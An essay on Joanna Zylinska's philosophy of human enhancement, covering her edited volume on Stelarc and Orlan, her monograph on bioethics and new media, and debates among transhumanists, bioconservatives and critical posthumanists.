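# Joanna Zylinska on human enhancement: "The Cyborg Experiments" and "Bioethics in the Age of New Media"

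## The dispute over human enhancement and Zylinska's two books

Joanna Zylinska is a media philosopher and artist who writes about how technology helps make people what they are. Her work bears on the dispute over human enhancement, the use of technology to give people capacities or a lifespan beyond what health requires. Supporters and opponents mostly begin with a human being and then ask whether technology should improve on it. Zylinska argues that humans have always depended on tools and media, so nobody can judge an enhancement against a natural human body.

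Zylinska was born in 1971 and grew up in Poland. She took her doctorate at the University of Wrocław and moved to Britain during her graduate studies. She taught at the University of Surrey Roehampton and then for many years at Goldsmiths, University of London, before joining King's College London in 2021 as Professor of Media Philosophy and Critical Digital Practice. According to her King's staff profile, *Joanna Zylinska*, she has written nine books, mainly about "the constitution of the human as both a species and a historical subject". Most of her writing on enhancement is in two earlier books, one that she edited and one that she wrote.

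*The Cyborg Experiments* (Zylinska, 2002), an edited volume published by Continuum, has fifteen contributors, including the performance artists Orlan and Stelarc, whose alterations of their own bodies are the book's subject. The contributors discuss questions such as whether the body has become obsolete and whether we have always been cyborgs (part organism, part machine). Zylinska titled her introduction "Extending McLuhan into the New Media Age", after Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist who described technologies as extensions of the human body. Taffel, in *Technology and the Body*, points out that McLuhan's view assumes an essential human body that existed before the extensions, an assumption Zylinska later disputed.

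The other book, *Bioethics in the Age of New Media* (Zylinska, 2009), is a philosophical monograph from MIT Press. Zylinska first goes through the theories bioethicists rely on, then turns to three cases: plastic surgery in a television makeover show, the reduction of the body to genetic code, and bioart, which uses living material such as tissue, blood or genes. She draws on continental philosophy and cultural theory, whereas most bioethicists draw on analytic philosophy. Gupta (2010), reviewing the book, warned that the theoretical chapters would shut out readers unfamiliar with the philosophers discussed.

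Only part of each book deals with enhancement as bioethicists discuss it. A year after the monograph, Zylinska (2010) addressed the bioethical debate directly in *Playing God, Playing Adam* and named her opponents on both sides. The article continues the monograph's argument and is the plainest statement of her position.

### From the altered astronaut to Haraway's cyborg

The engineer Manfred Clynes and the psychiatrist Nathan Kline coined the word cyborg, short for cybernetic organism, in 1960. They gave a paper on drugs, space and cybernetics at a US Air Force symposium that May (Quiet Babylon, *September is Cyborg Month*, 2010), and the magazine *Astronautics* ran an excerpt in September. The excerpt, *Cyborgs and Space* (Clynes and Kline, 1960), argued that altering the astronaut's body would be more logical than carrying an earthly environment into space. It compared an astronaut in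 a sealed cabin to a fish that takes a little water ashore. A clever enough fish, with a good laboratory and some training in physiology and engineering, would design an instrument that let it breathe air.

The body already regulates functions such as temperature and blood pressure without conscious effort. Clynes and Kline wanted to add components that would extend this self-regulation to new environments, and they called the organism and these components together a cyborg. In one design, a sensor reads the astronaut's blood pressure, a controller compares it with the value suited to space, and an implanted pump releases a drug to correct any difference. Such pumps already existed, and rats had carried them under the skin. Other proposals were closer to science fiction, including a fuel cell that would recycle carbon dioxide and do the work of the lungs. For flights of a year or more, they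 suggested cooling the astronaut's body, because a person at normal temperature uses about ten pounds of oxygen, fluid and food a day.

The machinery was meant to take over the routine work of staying alive, "leaving man free to explore, to create, to think, and to feel". Clynes and Kline proposed changing the astronaut's breathing, blood and sleep while leaving him much the same person. Their list of psychiatric hazards partly undercuts this. An astronaut in a psychotic episode might refuse medication, so they wanted someone on Earth or a crewmate to be able to trigger the drug pump.

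Donna Haraway, a feminist theorist of science trained in biology, took over the word "cyborg" in *A Cyborg Manifesto*, an essay that first appeared in 1985. She kept the definition, a hybrid of machine and organism, but applied it far more widely, writing that by the late twentieth century "we are cyborgs". She thought three boundaries had broken down. Language, tool use and social behaviour no longer separated humans convincingly from animals; machines had blurred the line between what develops by itself and what somebody designs; and microelectronics had made it hard to tell the physical from the non-physical. She called cyborgs the illegitimate offspring of militarism and patriarchal capitalism, and added that such offspring are often unfaithful to their origins.

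Haraway criticised the figure that the space programme had made famous, "an ultimate self untied at last from all dependency, a man in space". This is slightly unfair to Clynes and Kline, who coined the word "cyborg". Hester notes that they were well aware of how exposed a human being is in space, which is why they wanted to rebuild him. But they treated his dependence as an engineering problem, while Haraway considered dependence on machines and kinship with animals normal and in some respects welcome.

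In *We Are Borg*, Gunkel (2000) distinguishes the 1960 cyborg, an augmented human, from Haraway's cyborg, which is a name for what happens when the concept of the human wears away. Becoming a cyborg in Haraway's sense requires no surgery. Gunkel also notes that Haraway later retreated, saying she would be much more careful about who counts as "we" in "we are all cyborgs", because her account had ended up "further imperializing" the Malaysian factory worker it was supposed to include. Anyone who generalises about what "the human" has always been faces the same difficulty, including Zylinska. She used the cyborg in Haraway's sense, and later explained that in her books of 2001 and 2002 it stood for the human's kinship with other creatures and dependency on technology.

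### The case for enhancement

Transhumanism is the view that humans may and should use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death. According to *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005), transhumanists hold that enhancement technologies should be widely available, that individuals should have broad discretion over which to use, and that parents should normally have the right to choose enhancements for their future children.

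The British bioethicist John Harris went further in *Enhancing Evolution* (2007), which Zylinska criticises at length in her 2010 article. Harris held that enhancement can be a moral duty. In the passages Zylinska quotes, he looks forward to people who are "longer-lived, stronger, happier, smarter, fairer". His reasoning is hard to fault on its own terms. Doctors treat disease to spare people harm and do them good, and the same reason applies if a drug or a gene does a healthy person good, whether the result is called therapy or enhancement. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar point about the charge of "playing God", asking how inventing penicillin differs from using engineered genes against worse diseases.

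Bostrom and Savulescu (2008), in *Human Enhancement Ethics*, used this reasoning to challenge opponents of enhancement. Shoes improve on feet and clothes on skin, and learning to read physically alters the brain. Anyone who objects to enhancement must therefore define it in a way that excludes shoes and literacy, then show that this distinction matters morally. If nobody can do both, they conclude, enhancements deserve no special suspicion and people should judge them case by case.

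Nick Bostrom made a further argument in a 2003 essay that Zylinska also quotes. He wrote that our intuitions about value are "constrained by the narrowness of our experience". Beings who lived for centuries, or thought far better than we do, might discover goods that we cannot now appreciate, much as a small child cannot appreciate a good marriage. So a person's failure to see any point in such a life is weak evidence that it has none.

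### The defence of a given human nature

The thinkers Bostrom calls bioconservatives, including Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama, oppose using technology to modify human nature. The German social philosopher Jürgen Habermas made an unusually careful secular case for this position in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003). He defended a "right to an unmanipulated genetic heritage" and held that there is a categorical distinction between what has grown naturally and what somebody has made.

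Habermas feared, in words Zylinska quotes, a change in "the ethical self-understanding of persons" who determine their own lives and answer for what they do. He regarded it as necessary and right for parents to shape a child through upbringing, which a growing child can argue with, reinterpret and partly reject. But a child cannot answer back to a genome the parents selected, which carries their intentions into the child's body. On this account, an enhancement can do harm even when it works as intended, and a gift for music could do so as surely as a defect.

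The political philosopher Michael Sandel argued that enhancement damages the person who chooses it. In a passage Bostrom and Savulescu quote, he objects to a "drive to mastery" that loses sight of "the gifted character of human powers and achievements". They reply that this is a guess about psychology, since someone who uses enhancements might still understand that her talents are not all her own doing. They also jokingly propose that bottles of memory pills carry a warning about the loss of "openness to the unbidden", Sandel's phrase for the attitude he wants to protect. The reply works fairly well against Sandel but does little to answer Habermas, who objects to a relation between two people, whatever the parents felt.

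Human nature itself is harder to defend. Bostrom and Savulescu report that the bioethicist Eric Juengst responded to proposals for an international ban on "species altering" research by arguing that species change with every birth and death, and that nobody can preserve them "like a can of fruit". Bioethicists had thus recognised, well before anyone quoted Haraway to them, that the human is not fixed.

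### Critical posthumanism

Giubilini and Sanyal (2015), in *The Ethics of Human Enhancement*, sort the main camps in bioethics into permissive, restrictive and conservative. Critical posthumanism fits none of these categories because its adherents do not start by asking what to permit. They hold that the separate, self-sufficient human subject was always a fiction, and they do not call for human enhancement.

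The vocabulary of this dispute is confusing. For a transhumanist, a posthuman is a possible future being with capacities far beyond ours. Herbrechter (2024), in *Posthumanism 'Without' Technology*, treats the posthuman as a "figure" and distinguishes it from posthumanism and from the adjective posthumanist. On the critical side, the prefix marks a break with humanism, which Zylinska uses to mean the assumption that the human is a fixed and central value from which ethics starts. Transhumanists stay within humanism, since they want more of what humanists already prize, such as reason, health, autonomy and a long life.

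N. Katherine Hayles, a literary theorist on whom Zylinska draws in the monograph, shows how ordinary the critical posthumanist's cyborg can be. Gunkel cites her 1995 estimate that about a tenth of Americans were literally cyborgs because they had artificial organs, limbs, pacemakers or similar devices. Many more were cyborgs metaphorically, and her examples include a typist in a circuit with the screen and a neurosurgeon who operates by fibre-optic microscope. The philosophical argument rests mainly on the metaphorical cases, but these are easier to reject, because a critic can grant that the surgeon needs the microscope and still deny that it is part of the surgeon. Haraway's answer would be political as much as descriptive. People who accept what she called their "joint kinship with animals and machines" may be less inclined to dominate either, though she also warned that a cyborg world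 could equally mean a final grid of control over the planet.

### One implant, three arguments

Suppose a surgeon offers a healthy adult an implant that stores whatever she reads and returns it on demand.

Bostrom and Savulescu discuss something close to this case. They observe that a notepad can count as a memory enhancement, and that, cost and convenience aside, it is far from obvious why it should matter whether a phone number is in a pocket or in the brain. A transhumanist would see the implant as a better notepad. If it is safe and she wants it, they would see a benefit and no principled objection, and would then ask about price and access.

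Habermas wrote of "the intelligence of angels available on hard drives" as one of the fantasies that blur the distinction between the grown and the made. He would object less to this woman than to parents who ordered the implant for a baby, because she chooses for herself. But he would worry that she is less clearly responsible for a judgement based on memories that a manufacturer selected and ranked.

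A critical posthumanist denies that the woman has an unaided memory to compare with the new one, because she already remembers with the help of writing, photographs and other people. Bernard Stiegler, the French philosopher of technology from whom Zylinska takes much of her argument, counted even flint tools among the devices that hold memory outside the body. So the implant crosses no line between a natural mind and an artificial one. It may still be a bad idea. The remaining questions are who owns the memory store, who can read it, and what happens to people with ordinary memories once employers get used to enhanced ones.

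A transhumanist could ask every one of those questions. Bostrom and Savulescu include the "cultural and sociopolitical context" among the things that anyone judging an enhancement must consider. The two camps might well agree on what to do about the implant, but they differ over the person who receives it. Transhumanists see someone who was complete before the operation and now has something extra, while Zylinska sees someone whose abilities were never hers alone.

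### A human being before technology?

Zylinska disagrees with both Harris and Habermas on this point. Harris welcomes enhancement as a way to improve the individual, while Habermas fears it and wants to protect the individual. She argues that both nevertheless picture the individual as separate from tools, society and politics, with technology arriving from outside.

She opposes both with Stiegler's thesis of originary technicity, which holds that humans and their tools came into being together. Stiegler explains it partly through a Greek myth in which the god Epimetheus gives the animals qualities such as strength and speed and has none left for man. His brother Prometheus steals fire and skill in the arts to make up for the mistake. In this story, man has no equipment of his own, and what completes him comes from outside. Stiegler also argues from anatomy. A front limb becomes a hand rather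 than a paw when its owner can manipulate things with it, and those things are tools, so on his account no complete human existed before tools.

Advocates of enhancement already know much of this, as Zylinska admits. Harris lists shelter, cooking, clothing and language among the enhancement techniques of the past. Bostrom and Savulescu go further, writing that without such aids we could not survive, and that "maybe we would not even be fully human" in the few days before we died. They conclude that such a broad concept of enhancement is useless for defining a field of ethics. Zylinska could have written the same sentence about survival, but she takes it to show that the individual on whom the field depends is a fiction, and that it becomes impossible to be simply "for" or "against" enhancement.

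The history of tools is not enough to support her conclusion. Humans can owe their hands and language to technology and still be better or worse off, which is all that Harris requires, and Habermas can accept the whole account of the flint while objecting to what one person does to another's genome. Zylinska does not endorse every enhancement either. One of the two questions she sets herself in the article is whether all enhancements are equally desirable, culturally and politically, given that enhancement as such is part of being human. But that question arises only for readers who accept originary technicity, which she concedes may be "a very big 'if' for some". Her disagreement with both Harris and Habermas is also about this premise, since it concerns whether there is a human being prior to technology for anyone to improve or protect.

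## What "The Cyborg Experiments" argues through Stelarc and Orlan

Zylinska approached this premise through two performance artists in *The Cyborg Experiments*, eight years before she challenged Harris and Habermas. Stelarc, a Cypriot-Australian, attaches machines to his body and has put one inside it. Orlan, who is French, had surgeons reshape her face in front of cameras. Both appeared at the Institute of Contemporary Arts in London in May 1996, in a season that *Invaded Bodies* (Daniel, 1996) linked to the belief that the human body can no longer cope with modern life.

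### What the artists did

In his early performances, Stelarc hung by his skin from steel hooks, sometimes for hours. *Stelarc and the Obsolescence of the Body* (Salinas Quintana, 2025) describes a 1980 event in Japan in which a ring of stones served as counterweights. The Third Hand, from the same year, is a motorised hand built in Japan that Stelarc wears on his right arm. He controls it with signals that electrodes pick up from his abdominal and leg muscles, so his other two hands stay free.

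For *Stomach Sculpture* (1993), Stelarc put a machine in his stomach. An endoscopist helped him inflate his empty stomach and pass the machine down his throat as a closed capsule. Once in place, it opened, extended, flashed a light and beeped. Stelarc told Erić, Vesnić and Radinković in *Body Augmented* (2025) that this took six insertions over two days, and that he would have needed a serious operation to remove the mechanism if it had failed to close.

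In Stelarc's *Fractal Flesh* (1995), people elsewhere chose his movements over the internet for two days, six hours a day. A stimulation system sent voltage into the left side of his body, which moved involuntarily, while he continued to operate the Third Hand deliberately on his right. In *Ping Body*, which followed, the time that messages took to cross the internet and return triggered the movements, so no particular person was controlling him.

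Orlan's series of operations ran from 30 May 1990 until 1993. She modelled each feature on one in a famous work of art: the forehead of Leonardo's *Mona Lisa*, the chin of Botticelli's Venus, the mouth of Boucher's Europa. She stayed conscious under local anaesthetic and read aloud while the surgeons worked. Audiences in galleries abroad watched the 1993 operation in New York by satellite. That operation left her with an implant above each eyebrow, like two small horns. In the *Self-Hybridations*, from the late 1990s, she gave up surgery and used a computer to blend photographs of her face with images from other cultures, starting with pre-Columbian sculpture.

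None of this made either artist healthier or longer-lived, and Stelarc's third hand took so much concentration to move that it gave him little advantage. *An Order of Pure Decision*, a 1999 article on the pair, describes their experiments as a radical departure from how enhanced bodies are usually imagined. The experiments are useful to Zylinska because they apply the techniques of enhancement without promising improvement, so a viewer has to ask what else the techniques do to a person.

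### The obsolete body

Stelarc is best known for declaring that the body is obsolete. He asked whether a two-legged, breathing body with a 1,400-cc brain "is an adequate biological form", and answered that it is too slow and fragile for the machines it has built, and unfit for space. He once imagined a synthetic skin that would photosynthesise and absorb oxygen. People would need no lungs, mouth or gut, and the hollow body could hold machinery. Clynes and Kline had similar hopes for their fuel cell, though they wanted to leave the astronaut much as he was.

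This sounds like transhumanism, and many people have read it that way. *Kunst mellem krop og maskine* (2007), an article from Det Etiske Råd, the Danish Council on Ethics, places Stelarc very close to the transhumanists. It notes that he rejects the idea that technology should fit the body, jokingly called "ergonomic correctness", and thinks the body must also change to suit technology. The French sociologist David Le Breton, whom Salinas Quintana quotes, was more hostile. He thought Stelarc regarded the body as an outdated shell that people urgently need to escape.

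Stelarc was more guarded when Zylinska and the media theorist Gary Hall interviewed him for the volume. In passages that *Stelarc and the Body* reproduces, he called his writings no more than "poetic speculations" and denied having any "utopian or socially engineering schemes". He also said, "For me the body has always been a prosthetic body." He explained that walking on two legs freed early humans' other two limbs to make things, and that humans have depended on what they made ever since. Stiegler makes nearly the same argument about the hand.

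The two statements are hard to reconcile. If the body has always needed tools, it was never adequate alone, so it can hardly have become obsolete. Stelarc's best reply would be that the tools have changed faster than the body, but this leaves open which of them should be changed to fit the other. In *Thinking the body aloud*, her 2003 review of the volume, Goodall advised readers to treat his commentary as part of the performance, a provocation that never becomes dogma.

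Her advice holds up only in part. In *Body Augmented*, more than twenty years later, Stelarc agreed with Stiegler by name and said that his projects were more about augmentation than enhancement. He had told Denejkina (2015), in *The Body is Obsolete*, that he disliked the word "enhancement" because it contains a value judgement. But few transhumanists go further than he did in the 2025 interview, where he said, "What is needed is a splitting of our species", and suggested that our only contribution might be to supply the brains for robots that carry intelligence beyond the Earth.

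### Where the contributors disagree

The volume has four parts. The opening chapter of the first, "The Cyborg Links", sets Stelarc against Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher who considered modern technology a way of seeing the world and not just a stock of devices. Heidegger feared that people would become, in Salinas Quintana's paraphrase, technical functionaries. Stelarc, who calls himself "the body" and looks for its design faults, seems to be an example of what Heidegger feared. Yet his machines are hardly efficient, and an audience watching strangers make a man's arm jerk may well become more suspicious of technology.

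The sharpest challenge to Zylinska comes from Jones and Sofoulis (2002), who argue in *Stelarc and Orlan in the Middle Ages* that the artists talk in modern terms that go back to Descartes, while their performances have a distinctly medieval character. They compare the artists to flagellants, who hurt their bodies to prove their devotion to Christ. They suggest that Stelarc and his audience are proving their devotion to "secular ideals about beauty, agency, technology, progress and evolution". They call his position a perverse Cartesianism, because a conscious mind sets up the whole event in order to give up control of the body.

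Stelarc rejects this. He told Zylinska and Hall that talk of inner essences and egos was a habit of language, and that "we've never really had a mind of our own". He later said that in *Fractal Flesh* the split ran down the middle of his body, not between body and mind. But Jones and Sofoulis have a point about how the performances came about. Stelarc decided to hold *Fractal Flesh* for six hours a day, agreed to the voltage and could have called it off, so he controlled the arrangement in which he lost control of his body.

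The second part is called "The Obsolete Body?" It includes Appleby's essay "Planned Obsolescence", named after the practice of designing products to wear out. According to *Stelarc and the Body*, Appleby is one of several critics who interpret Stelarc through "becoming", a term that the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari used for change without a fixed end point. On this view, a body is never a finished model that a better one could replace, which makes the slogan much less threatening.

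In the same part, Edward Scheer writes about performances in which an avatar, a computer-generated figure, moves Stelarc's body. Stelarc had to restrict the avatar to movements that human joints allow, because others could have injured him. So the supposedly obsolete body set the limits for the new technology.

Part three, "Self-hybridation", is mainly about Orlan. Part four turns to ethics and includes a defence of "prefigurative" art. Political activists use that word for living now by the rules of the society they hope to create. Applied to Orlan and Stelarc, it suggests that an artist can try out a body before other people have to live in one. Stelarc similarly described his work to Denejkina as producing "contestable futures" that people might examine and would mostly discard. Trying out the future this way is hard to reconcile with the volume's last chapter, in which Zylinska treats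 the future as something nobody can rehearse.

### From McLuhan to the monstrous stranger

Zylinska's introduction starts from McLuhan's idea that technologies extend the body. The wheel extends the foot, and electric media extend the nervous system beyond the skin. In a review of a book on digital media, Nayar (2009) plainly states the assumption that the body comes first. He describes the body as the original and technology as a prosthesis that enhances its functions. He attributes this view to artists like Stelarc, but Stelarc had told Zylinska and Hall the opposite.

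Her closing chapter, "'The Future ... Is Monstrous': Prosthetics as Ethics", depends on a different idea of prosthesis. The word ordinarily means a replacement for a part that a complete body has lost. The literary theorist David Wills, whom *The Uncertainty of Placing Prosthetic Bodies* quotes, argued that even an intact body is "always already imperfect" and dependent on other things, so a prosthesis is never simply a foreign object added to a whole. *Bioethics Otherwise, or, How to Live with Machines, Humans, and Other Animals* (Zylinska, 2015) later connected the cyborg of the 2002 volume with Stiegler's originary technicity, which leads to the same conclusion.

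She moves from this to ethics. If the self was never sealed, Stelarc's machines show that it was already open rather than breaking into it. According to Det Etiske Råd, she thinks Stelarc practises a kind of hospitality because he welcomes technology and other people into his own body. She hoped that such art would encourage people to think of themselves as less bounded and more connected. In a phrase Goodall quotes from the chapter, the work of both artists raises questions "of hospitality and welcome, of embracing incalculable difference".

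The chapter's title echoes Derrida. He argued that anything truly new looks monstrous when it arrives, because it fits no existing category, and that a future without monsters would be merely predictable and programmable. Hospitality, in his sense, means welcoming someone before knowing who they are. Zylinska applies this idea to the prosthesis, and through it to the stranger in general. She also draws on Levinas, who held that the otherness of another being obliges us to respond.

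The argument suits some of the works better than others. In *Fractal Flesh*, Stelarc let strangers move his body, and he could not know what they would make him do. *Stomach Sculpture* is a harder case, since nobody can wrong a metal capsule by refusing to swallow it. Stelarc noticed the difference himself. When his interviewers in *Body Augmented* asked about hospitality, he accepted the word but said that he was welcoming the artefact more than the other. Orlan's work is a harder case still, because she chose her new features in advance from well-known paintings and sculptures, so she largely knew what she was welcoming.

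### A premise that both sides can use

A transhumanist can accept that humans have always been technical and conclude that further enhancement is only more of the same. If there is no natural baseline, nobody can object that an implant departs from it. Stelarc reasons this way. In his conversation with Denejkina, he repeated that the body has always been prosthetic. He also asked whether people should accept their biological limits or live longer and increase their brain capacity, and said, "I see no reasons why not to do this."

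*Stelarc and the Body* concludes that viewers can fully appreciate the performances only if they already accept, with Derrida or Stiegler, that humans come into being through technology. Someone who thinks of the body as complete in itself will see a man with a machine strapped to his arm, so the performances do not prove the premise.

Zylinska adds to originary technicity the idea that the future is incalculable. Harris has a list of the improvements he wants, and he measures future people on a scale that present people have drawn up. A Derridean host cannot have such a list, and she cannot assume that she will be the same person after the guest has moved in. This undermines the picture of enhancement as a purchase, in which a customer picks a new ability and otherwise stays as she was.

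It does not rule out enhancement, though. Bostrom also thinks that the future may contain goods nobody can now recognise, and he could describe his openness to posthuman lives as hospitality. But he offers these unknown goods as a reason to go ahead, whereas Derrida's host has no assurance that the stranger brings anything good. Sandel's "openness to the unbidden", which he uses against enhancement, is surprisingly close to Derrida. Parents who accept whatever child arrives are hospitable in an ordinary sense, unlike parents who select the child's genes.

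So Zylinska gives a reason to reject the inference from "we have always used tools" to "this new tool will improve us", but no comparable reason to refuse the tool itself. A host who may turn away a dangerous guest needs some way to recognise danger, and the history of human dependence on technology does not provide one.

### Pain, disability and who pays

This talk of openness can obscure the pain involved. Stelarc's performances left him with infections that lasted a month, and Jones and Sofoulis are right to centre their reading on the suffering. Stelarc insists that he does not seek pain, and told the interviewers in *Body Augmented* that it "collapses distinctions of mind and body". That is some evidence for Zylinska's view of the self. But he chose the pain, as Orlan chose her operations, and most people who come to depend on a prosthesis did not choose the loss that made them need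 it.

Disabled people have complained about how the word "prosthesis" is used. Petrick's *The Computer as Prosthesis* suggests that the idea in its title may have begun with a 1978 paper by Seymour Papert and Sylvia Weir on computing for disabled users. Theorists have since applied the word to nearly every tool, which has made the people who wear prostheses hard to see. *The Promise of Prosthetics Is a Curse*, in Electric Literature, describes strangers who want to hear about technological wonders and take no interest when the writer replies that her prosthesis is "held on with Velcro". She objects that prosthetics promise an end to disability and let people stop worrying about building a ramp.

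Zylinska makes no such promise. Her theory treats dependence as normal, which many disabled people would welcome. But if everyone has a prosthesis, the word no longer distinguishes people who need a particular device and cannot get it. *Engineering Cyborg Ideology*, a review in Electronic Book Review, similarly criticized another study of the cyborg for including almost nothing on what these technologies mean to actual people in particular circumstances. Goodall, writing in April 2003 during the invasion of Iraq, thought that talk of obsolete bodies was itself becoming obsolete when the urgent question about technology was whether the water supply would come back. She exempted Zylinska's chapter because she thought questions about boundaries and strangers were exactly what a period of "paranoid nationalism" needed.

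The other gap is cost. Telepolis' *Prosthetics And The Virtual Body* predicts that patent holders will control complex bodily technologies and sell them as luxuries. When Denejkina asked Stelarc whether people without implants might fall behind, he granted that some would be able to afford what others could not, and added, "But this has always been the case." He is right about the history, but people have had unequal tools for as long as they have had tools, so originary technicity gives no grounds for objecting to the tools or the inequality.

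## What "Bioethics in the Age of New Media" proposes, and its critics

In *Bioethics in the Age of New Media*, published seven years after *The Cyborg Experiments*, Zylinska tries to explain what people who have always depended on technology owe to one another and to other creatures. She calls her account a bioethics, a word most readers associate with hospital committees, and part of her argument is about what the word should mean.

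### The complaint against bioethics

Zylinska took her picture of the field largely from *Bioethics: An Anthology* (1999), edited by the philosophers Helga Kuhse and Peter Singer. The typical figure she finds there is a rational person, perhaps a doctor or a patient, who weighs the options and decides. This person wants a rule that would hold for anyone in the same position, and does not ask what a human being is. In a later essay, Zylinska made the complaint political, calling bioethical debate "primarily procedural" and saying that questions of moral agency, political influence and economic interest are settled before it begins. For example, a committee that checks whether a patient understood the risks of a nose job has already assumed that the decision is hers alone, and will not ask how other people influenced her to dislike her nose.

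Vaage (2016), in *What Ethics for Bioart?*, describes a real committee that faced this kind of difficulty. In the early 2000s, artists at the University of Western Australia submitted a project for ethical approval, and the members decided they were not qualified to judge its aims. They chose to assess its scientific merits first and then sponsor a debate on using animals in art. They also hoped for a new committee with artistic expertise, but fifteen years later the same committees were still reviewing such projects. Zylinska could cite this as proof that the procedure fails when a project has no scientific purpose. But the members recognised the problem themselves, and biologists and artists told Vaage that applying for clearance can make artists more aware of the dangers.

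It is hard to accuse Singer of leaving the human unexamined, because he has argued for decades that belonging to the human species gives nobody a greater moral claim. Zylinska's best answer is that he still draws a moral line, though in a different place. He asks whether a being can suffer, or is aware of itself over time, and a rational human adult is still the one asking. The contributors to the anthology also disagree with one another. The *Bibliografia* of the Polish edition of her book lists three of their essays. John Finnis and Don Marquis oppose abortion on quite different grounds, while Laura Purdy asks whether pregnant women are "fetal containers".

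Against this tradition, Zylinska returns to Van Rensselaer Potter, the American biochemist who coined the word "bioethics". Vaage dates the coinage to 1971, but the *Bibliografia* includes a 1970 article by Potter called "Bioethics, the Science of Survival". Potter wanted an interdisciplinary ethics that covered medicine but also humanity's obligations to the whole ecosystem. Zylinska's definition is similarly broad. She calls bioethics an "ethics of life", covering both the physical existence of single organisms and their political organisation into populations.

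Zylinska uses Potter selectively, though. She wanted the scope of his bioethics without its human-centred goal, which was survival, above all that of our own species.

### An obligation without content

For Levinas, obligation comes before the self, whereas most moral theories start with a person who then works out what she owes. When someone faces me, I already have to respond, and even walking away is a response. I cannot put off the demand until I have seen reasons for it, because asking for reasons is already a way of answering that person. So before the anthology's rational decider begins to deliberate, she already has an obligation she never agreed to.

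Levinas was thinking of a human face. In an essay about his years as a prisoner of war, he remembered a stray dog called Bobby, who greeted the Jewish prisoners as men when their guards treated them as less than human. Levinas called him "the last Kantian in Nazi Germany", but added that Bobby lacked the brain to turn his maxims into universal laws. Zylinska extends Levinas's own reasoning to animals. If the other obliges me because I can never fully grasp it, I cannot exclude animals by claiming to know what they are.

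Zylinska brings machines into her ethics through originary technicity, the idea that tools helped to make humans what they are. If that is true of two people who meet, neither can separate the human part of the encounter and respond only to that. This step is weaker because it shows that machines belong to the relations in which people have obligations to each other, but not that anyone has obligations to a machine. For example, a doctor who switches off a pacemaker may wrong the patient without wronging the device.

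Zylinska draws on Derrida's idea of hospitality to explain how to respond. In *Of Hospitality* he asks us to say yes to whoever or whatever turns up, including animals and the dead. He knew that nobody could run a household or a country this way. Actual laws of hospitality set conditions, such as requiring guests to give a name, show papers or limit their stay. Derrida thought that an unconditional welcome needs such laws to have any effect, although they always compromise it. The host therefore has to decide each time without a formula.

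Zylinska therefore calls her ethics non-normative. She proposes a "content-free obligation towards other beings and forms of life" (quoted in Gupta). The obligation is real, but nobody can say what it requires until somebody or something arrives.

### The makeover show, the code and the rabbit

*The Swan* was a reality show on the American network Fox in 2004. Women who considered themselves ugly spent three months away from their families and from mirrors while surgeons, dentists, a trainer and a therapist worked on them. Each then saw her new face on camera, and the most successful competed in a beauty pageant. Zylinska based her chapter about the show on her article *Of Swans and Ugly Ducklings* (2007), in which she pointed out that the show's makers had borrowed from zoology and turned the survival of the fittest into entertainment.

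The women agreed to take part, and some may well have been happier afterwards, which is roughly what Harris asks of an enhancement. Zylinska sees the process as discipline, drawing on Michel Foucault, the French philosopher who used the word biopolitics for governing people by managing their bodies, health and lives. Such government works best when people manage themselves. The contestants voluntarily submitted to experts and a diet, then to a jury that ranked them by a single idea of beauty, and viewers at home could learn to rank themselves the same way.

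This is a good account of what a signed consent form leaves out, but it does not explain why the result is bad. A music conservatoire also isolates people, drills them and has a jury rank them, and most of us approve of that. To condemn *The Swan*, Zylinska needs a further judgement, for instance that a single standard of beauty harms women, which she cannot derive from hospitality. The media theorist Mark Poster also wrote about the show, in "Swan's Way". His essay appeared in the same issue of *Configurations* as her article, so it was probably a companion piece and not a reply.

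Zylinska's second case is the habit of calling DNA "the secret of life". *Time* magazine used the phrase as a headline in February 2003, for the fiftieth anniversary of the discovery of the double helix. She objects that this reduces the body to a two-dimensional code. It also makes enhancement look easy, since people who think of the body as a text will think of improving it as editing.

Her third case is bioart, whose most famous example is Eduardo Kac's *GFP Bunny*. According to *Biotech Aesthetics*, Kac, a Chicago artist, worked with a French agricultural research institute in 2000 to put genetic material from a jellyfish into a rabbit embryo. The rabbit, Alba, could glow green under ultraviolet light because of the green fluorescent protein that gives the work its name. Kac wanted to take her home to live with his family, but the laboratory would not let her go.

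Vaage reports that the scientist with whom Kac said he had collaborated gave a different account. The laboratory did produce rabbits with the protein, but they did not glow a uniform green as in Kac's well-known picture. Alba may not have been specially designed for art. The writer and artist Ellen Levy considers this an ethical problem, because Kac may have encouraged others to carry out a genetic manipulation that he neither performed nor commissioned.

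Glowing did not benefit the rabbit, so *GFP Bunny* separates the technique of enhancement from any benefit, much as Stelarc and Orlan had done. Critics usually ask whether an artist has the right to manipulate life. Zylinska considers that question valid but, in words Vaage quotes, does not count it among "*the best questions* we can ask about bioart". She would rather ask what life is and how organisms relate to each other. She thinks bioartists are well placed to ask these questions because nobody expects them to produce economic growth, but admits that many of their works fall short of this.

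The media scholar Carol Gigliotti finds the enterprise absurd. She argues that artists cannot make humans part of a wider continuum of life by manipulating other forms of life, and that trying to do so only strengthens the human-centred attitude they say they oppose. Vaage complains that Gigliotti gets some of the biology wrong, but thinks she is right to question Kac's claims. The objection also raises a problem for the idea of hospitality. Kac's plan to bring Alba home was literally hospitable, but by his own account he had also commissioned her to his own specification, so he was hardly welcoming a stranger.

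### The ear on Stelarc's arm

Stelarc's *Ear on Arm* suits Zylinska better, because he experimented on himself. In 1996 he first imagined the extra ear on the side of his head, but the NZ Herald reports that this placement was not considered safe. Brunel University's *ARTICULATED HEAD and EAR ON ARM* dates the first surgery to 2006.

In *Ear On Arm*, Stelarc describes two operations. Surgeons first put a silicone implant under the skin of his forearm, and injections of saline solution gradually stretched the skin over it. Some of the skin died, so they cut it away and moved the ear further round the arm. In the second operation they inserted an ear-shaped scaffold of porous polyethylene and used suction to draw the skin over it. His own tissue grew into the pores and held the scaffold in place. They also put in a miniature microphone, which transmitted the surgeon's voice clearly even through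 a face mask and a plaster cast. Several weeks later an infection forced them to remove the microphone.

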